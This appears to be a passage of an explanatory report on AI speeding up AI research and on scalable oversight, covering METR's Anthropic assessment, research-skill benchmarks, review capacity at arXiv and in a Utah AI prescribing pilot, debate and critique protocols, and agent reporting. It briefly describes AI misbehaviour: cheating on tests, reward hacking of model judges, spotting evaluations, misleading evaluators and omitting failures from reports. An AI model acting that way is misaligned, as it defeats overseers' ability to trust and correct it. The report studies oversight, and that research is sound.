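| AECI with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The public can't check METR's judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

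METR's figures also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how they relate to wider real-world ability. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly a year later, so it may have got the same boost late. This explanation fits the public scores well, but outsiders can't weigh it against the evidence METR saw.

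The dispute also concerns experiments, which are how AI researchers check their ideas. An AI system might propose a thousand changes to a training procedure in an afternoon, but somebody still has to pay for the computing time to test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress depends equally on research labour L and experiment computing C:

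software progress ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays on its usual path, making software progress 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much labour. Cotra thinks software progress must be 2 to 3 times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast, because growth in training compute supplies the rest. That implies 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, and perhaps 10 times by now, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

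Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey about automating research and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of the questions.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that computing for experiments (C) probably grew faster than usual, because a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it if AI makes researchers more productive. In Cotra's formula, tripling labour is enough to triple software progress if experiment computing also triples. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute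 didn't cause the acceleration, but that finding doesn't rule out experiment computing as a cause.

### Inventing a training method

Even when an experiment is well defined, someone still has to decide what to try. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, which used a recent human-authored paper that the models had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Agents could succeed with any new method that matched SDPO's improvement.

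Owen and Bye's answer to their title question is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. If SDPO had raised a test score from 50 to 70, the best attempts would have raised it to 53.

This result complicates verifier's law, because a program can score an InnovationEval attempt. The difficulty comes earlier, when an agent must choose among many ideas and can't tell from a disappointing first experiment whether an idea was bad or only needed adjusting. The comparison also sets a high bar for the agents, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and a typical researcher trying to match SDPO on the same budget might fail too. Since the standard is a single human method, the 15% figure is weak evidence of how agents would do on another problem.

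Agents do much better when someone else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the measure of experimental skill that Hall and Myers cite, has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so the model can't raise its score by programming better. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

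The rate of improvement depends on how researchers measure it. The best models' computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, their skill has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two measures can diverge when scores level off. Suppose an expert and a model each reach 72 points after 40 hours of computing, and the model's successor reaches 72 in 10 hours but finishes at 73. The successor is four times as efficient, but its final score is only one point higher. The added efficiency helps a company that has limited computing for experiments, but does very little for one that needs a better final method.

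The choice of problem is harder to score. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. Using later papers as an answer key makes the proposals easy to check, but a good proposal that nobody pursued would score badly. A model trained on this reward might learn to predict fashions in research.

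Anthropic similarly reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. METR's tests of evaluation design suggest the same pattern.

### Forecasts that depend on cheap tests

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on assumptions about how AI's research judgement will improve. The AI Futures model, published in December 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding, then estimates how quickly AI will get better at choosing experiments. Better choices make experiments more productive for the same amount of computing power, which leads to better AI and still better choices.

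Researchers usually have to judge new ideas by cheap tests on small models. A gain in these tests may disappear at full scale, or the metric may not track anything of real value. Suppose 100 changes lower the loss of a small model, 40 of them also lower the loss of a large model, and 20 of those 40 make the large model better at work that people want. Researchers can identify the 40 with a larger training run, which may cost millions of dollars, but they have to measure more than loss to identify the 20.

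A forecaster who counted all 100 changes as progress would overstate the useful gains fivefold. AI companies could use their own records to check how often small-scale gains survive in large models, but they would need other tests to measure how often those gains are useful.

### Whether safety research will fall behind

The same difference in checking could make AI much more helpful for building powerful systems than for making them safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. Work that raises a measurable number is the easiest to check, followed by ordinary experimental science. Conceptual work, such as arguments about how a much more capable system would behave, is the hardest.

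The argument that safety research will lag depends on four premises:

1. AI improves fastest at work that is cheap to check.
2. Capability research consists largely of such work.
3. Safety research depends more on questions that no quick experiment can settle.
4. Companies won't make up the difference by giving safety research more people, computing or time.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, given the rapid progress on human-graded freelance projects. The second is partly true. Loss, training speed and benchmark scores give quick feedback, but capability research also needs the kind of invention that InnovationEval tests. If agents stay poor at such invention, people will remain a bottleneck in both fields.

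The third premise has the strongest support. Engineers notice a faulty optimizer in a large training run because the loss stops falling, but a new model built with a faulty safety method may behave well for months before an unusual situation exposes the fault. Safety researchers also want to know about models more capable than any they can test. The alignment researcher John Wentworth warned in 2025 that early AI systems doing research might produce convincing but incorrect safety work, and that people would rely on it because they couldn't tell it was wrong.

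#### Safety work with measurable results

One reply is that much safety research does produce numbers. *ImpossibleBench*, for example, measured how much less GPT-5 cheated when it was allowed to stop and ask for human intervention. An AI agent could try a thousand variations on that remedy and keep the best, as it could with an optimizer. Carlsmith is relatively hopeful about automating this kind of experimental work, and thinks the automated work could then help with the conceptual work.

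A low cheating rate on today's model isn't direct evidence about its successor. Models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the set-up looks fake, so good behaviour on a test may not carry over to real use. Researchers can test a method for finding faults by planting one in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. But a method that finds planted faults may still miss those that arise naturally, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found with their detector.

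#### Science with weak feedback

A second reply is that human scientists often make progress without quick checks. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, when nobody could measure the movement. Geologists gathered indirect evidence from fossils and rocks, and later from the sea floor, and most accepted the idea by the end of the 1960s. AI systems that learned from this kind of reasoning might make similar progress in safety research. AI systems have already become much better at designing political science studies, even though no program can certify a design.

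This reply shows that research can advance under weak feedback, but the concern is about relative speed. A delay of half a century was acceptable for continental drift but would be far too long for a safety method that a company needs before its next model, which may be only months away. On present evidence, a lag seems likely in predicting how stronger models will behave, and much less certain in the parts of safety research that have good tests.

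#### Limits based on loss

The fourth premise is about what companies choose to do, and outsiders know little about it. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Companies could also slow capability research until safety research catches up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki in which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

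Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would respond to such a limit by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. If Ivanov's figure for open-weight models applied to leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

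The milestone is harder to specify than the limit. A developer can check the limit by running the model on a fixed set of text and calculating whether its loss has fallen below 0.70. The milestone is that people understand the model well enough to go further, and there is no comparable calculation for that.

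## What human overseers can and cannot check

Human overseers are responsible for deciding whether people understand a model well enough to build a stronger one. They can fail because they have more work to read than time to read it, or because they can't judge the work however long they spend on it. Hiring more reviewers helps only with the first problem, since a hundred people who can't follow an argument in number theory are hardly better able to check it than one.

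### More output than anyone can read

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 replies to customers, and 1% of them are bad. Reviewers read a random 5% and catch 60% of the bad replies they see. Those 500 replies contain about 5 of the 100 bad ones, so reviewers catch about 3, and the other 97 reach customers. They would catch about 5 if they never missed a bad reply they read, or about 6 if they read twice as many replies at the same catch rate. At ten minutes a reply, reading 500 takes 83 hours, and reading all 10,000 would take one person most of a working year.

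Random sampling is much better at estimating how often a system fails than at stopping individual failures. If overseers check 500 random replies, catch three bad ones, and are known to catch 60% of the bad replies they check, then about 1% of all replies are probably bad. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, but it rules out a failure rate of 10%. This calculation requires knowing the catch rate, which overseers can estimate by planting known bad replies among the real ones, though real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

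Reviewers can also choose which replies to read. If another model flags 500 replies that contain half of the bad ones, reviewers who read only those will catch 30 instead of 3. But they will learn little about the replies that the model didn't flag, so it makes sense to read a small random sample as well.

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, ran into the problem of volume in 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The later batch also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Volunteer moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and AI tools have weakened that limit. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it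 works out better rules and tools.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The objection is fair, because the cap restricts careful authors with good papers as much as careless authors with bad ones, but moderators don't have time to tell these authors apart.

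arXiv cut the output to fit the reviewers. In Utah, a pilot programme for AI prescribing will instead reduce the reviewing as the output grows. Since October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For up to 500 patients after that, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Physicians then check only a sample.

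Accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians independently approving each early prescription, then reviews at least once a week, and finally a 10% sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician, daily reviews, and a weekly sample.

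According to ABC News, the pilot can move to its next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. A clean record in the first stage is weak evidence about rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100 patients. With 500 patients, that chance falls below 1%, but for a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 500 patients is about 61%.

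The 10% sample will miss most individual mistakes. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 are wrong, the sample will contain one of them about every two months. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, so a patient whose skin burns should get a doctor's attention. The sample matters most for mistakes that patients can't notice, such as treating another skin condition as acne.

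The pilot also limits the harm a missed mistake can do. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the app can choose only from preapproved treatments, doesn't offer oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne. Reviewing chemotherapy decisions this lightly would be much harder to defend.

Who does the reviewing also matters. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own system, and the state doesn't endorse the technology. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, had the same weakness. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the small sample behind its first five months of results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review.

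### Work that more time won't settle

Physicians can judge an acne prescription in minutes. In 2022 John Wentworth argued that when people expect harder work to be easier to check than to produce, as they often do, they are generalizing from a biased selection of problems like sudoku. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP are easier to check than to solve, but NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

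Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But a checker who must judge any program submitted has an impossible job, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop both RLHF and debate, replied that checkers don't have to accept whatever work they are given. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches. Confirming the height would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

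The producer can also make work easier to check by supplying evidence with it. For example, to confirm that 8,051 is the product of two primes, a checker has to search for its factors, and for a number with hundreds of digits that search may be impractical. If the producer supplies the factors, 83 and 97, the checker only needs to multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the producer may be an adversary, because the checker then has to be right about everything the producer might send. Peer reviewers can do their job partly because nobody expects them to catch every mistake. Writing secure software is easier than confirming that somebody else's software is secure.

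Christiano agreed about the software but drew a different lesson. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while a defender has to examine the whole program. But the flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, and developers can use other AI systems to find it. Another commenter pointed out that confirming and fixing each reported flaw doesn't establish that none remain.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how often people fail to recognise a flaw even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth argued that such cases would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. In software, a person who reports a vulnerability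 can prove it exists by demonstrating an attack. Christiano had also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found the flaws fairly easy to recognise once someone had explained the trick.

Christiano's reply works best where a demonstration can settle the argument. It is less reassuring about the minimum-wage memo. A critic can argue that the neighbouring state is a poor comparison, and the governor will understand the objection but have no way to find out whether it is right.

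#### Honest mistakes and misleading work

A catch rate measured on honest mistakes also may not hold when the producer is trying to mislead. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the honest mistakes in a set of financial reports. Honest mistakes turn up in all sorts of places, so the reviewers would probably catch about 60% in the next set from the same source. But a producer that wanted to mislead, and knew which mistakes the reviewers overlook, would make only those. The catch rate could then fall close to zero even though the reviewers were just as careful.

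Training can have a similar effect without any intention to mislead, as happened with the models that learned to convince evaluators. Overseers therefore can't rely on a rate measured on one model's work when they review its successor's. They have to measure it again, which requires some cases where they know the right answer.

### Debate

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that help people judge work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best-known methods, debate:

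1. An AI system answers a question and argues for its answer.
2. A second system, often a copy of the same model, argues against it.
3. The two reply to each other, narrowing their disagreement until it turns on something small.
4. A judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner at the other's expense.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has made a large change to a company's software. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes only the step that calls a library written by someone else. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A judge now only has to look up which version the company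 runs, without understanding the rest of the change.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps. The first debater divides it into ten parts and states the result of each, and the critic disputes one part. They then repeat the process on the disputed part. After six rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it directly.

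#### The 2018 result

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that a judge with limited computing time could, in principle, settle every problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge sees a single proposed solution instead of a debate, it can check the problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

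Board games show how a debate can make a claim easier to check. Checking that one side has a winning position may mean considering every possible reply to every move. With ten options at each turn and forty turns, there are 10<sup>40</sup> lines of play. But if two perfect players play the game out, a spectator has to watch only forty moves to learn who had the winning position.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, each finding its best argument no matter how much computing that takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this assumption too strong. The judge must also decide the last small question correctly. For AI systems, training would have to produce debaters that play well enough for the truth to win, and a theorem about perfect play can't guarantee that training will do so.

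#### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater defends a false answer with a 100-step argument. Both debaters know that some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which. Under the original rules, the honest critic has to choose a step to challenge, and a random choice would find the flaw only 1% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

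An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This requirement removes most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to locate a flaw it suspects. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability and has to argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can lower its probabilities, and the prover loses if it can't tell which of them is wrong.

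Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computing power than the prover. But some correct arguments also lose, because small doubts about each step compound. If a correct proof needs all 100 of its steps, and the estimator gives each step an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

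An honest prover is therefore guaranteed to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. For example, a case for some software might rest on 100 independent tests, any 80 of which would be enough. If each test has a 95% chance of passing, the case almost certainly holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust delicate arguments about fuzzy matters anyway. That advice is sensible for a policy memo but works less well for long mathematical proofs, which are often as delicate as the 100-step example.

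The theorem itself was hard to check. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Critiques written by models

A simpler method keeps only the critic, a model that reads a piece of work and lists its faults. A person or a weaker model then decides whether those faults are real. The method applies Christiano's point that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

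*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early evidence. Critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code (Saunders et al., 2022; McAleese et al., 2024). The models also invented flaws, so someone had to check the critiques too. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether flaws become easier or harder for reviewers to find as models grow.

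Elasky and colleagues then tested debate and critiques with a weaker model as the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge had to decide whether it was correct. In one version, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its answer without a critic. In the other, a critic that was free to agree or disagree also took part. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

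| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
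| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The Gemini result is good evidence for Christiano's side. The judge could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet it judged answers much better when a critic could show it, for example, where an answer contradicted the puzzle. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. A critic that has this effect is especially useful in training, because accepting wrong answers does the most damage on hard questions.

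In the two pairs with no real gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic was present, the judges also checked the answer much less often and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs, but it suggests an easy test to run before relying on such a system. A developer can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on problems with known answers, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

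Letting the two sides rebut each other added nothing measurable, so one critique did nearly all the work of a full debate.

### Debate when the judge is weaker

Many earlier experiments gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have, such as the text of a story. Debate often helped, perhaps mainly because the debaters quoted the passages that mattered. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but when they could see all the relevant material, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

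In 2025 Engels and co-workers studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system widens. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to take about 91% of the points. They tested four contests between overseer and system, including debate and finding backdoors hidden in code, and then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Across a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three. The rates were lower still at larger gaps. These figures come from fitted curves and simple games, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact percentages.

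#### Using debate as a reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested whether a critic can keep a model judge reliable during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems and used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They measured accuracy against the problems' known answers but kept those answers out of the reward.

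In the debate version, one copy of the model solved the problem and another wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the reward kept rising. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level while the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

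The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Elasky and colleagues found no value in rebuttals, but they weren't training the models. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a further round of debate made up for a weaker judge.

Debate alone didn't protect the judge from exploitation. In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting them to 150 words solved this but stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. In a similar experiment by Wells and co-workers, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned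 to win with spurious objections.

#### People as judges

Almost all of this evidence comes from models judging maths, code and puzzles. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

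Each human judge chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, a single copy defended one statement, which might be the false one, and answered the judge's questions. Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges.

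| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, and their 16-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But that figure somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started ten points below those who heard from one adviser. The two groups finished about nine points apart. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also too low to rely on for any important decision, since tossing a coin would get half of these questions right.

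Weighting each person's vote by their confidence raised groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards made no difference. Of the people who read a debate, whether or not they then discussed it, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. Overseers could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

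The results for model judges suggest that taking people out of the process is risky. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's judgements, made little difference to most of the other commercial models, and reduced the small Gemma model to roughly the level of guessing. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in holding the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

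Experts already knew the answer to every question in the study, so the debates tested whether an argument can persuade a non-expert of established knowledge. This is useful for medical advice or technical questions. Nobody has run a comparable test on questions like the effect of raising the minimum wage, because there are no agreed answers to score the judges against.

### What agents leave out of their reports

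When an AI agent works for hours, the overseer usually reads the agent's own summary instead of the full record. This leaves much less to read, but the agent chooses what the overseer sees and may leave out something that went wrong.

An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement because it leaves nothing in the report to look up. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total of $4.6 million. The arithmetic is right, the total looks plausible, and the manager has no reason to ask about March. Even a manager who learned of the gap couldn't tell from the report whether the agent was careless or deceptive.

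Omissions of this kind are easy to find if somebody looks in the right place. The computer's log records that the agent tried to open a file and failed, so a program can compare the log with the report, or a second model can act as critic and point to the line. The manager can then confirm the omission in seconds. A log would not help if the author of a policy memo, human or AI, had read a study that contradicted the memo's conclusion and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. A critic could name the study, but the governor would still have to decide whether leaving it out was a fault or good judgement.
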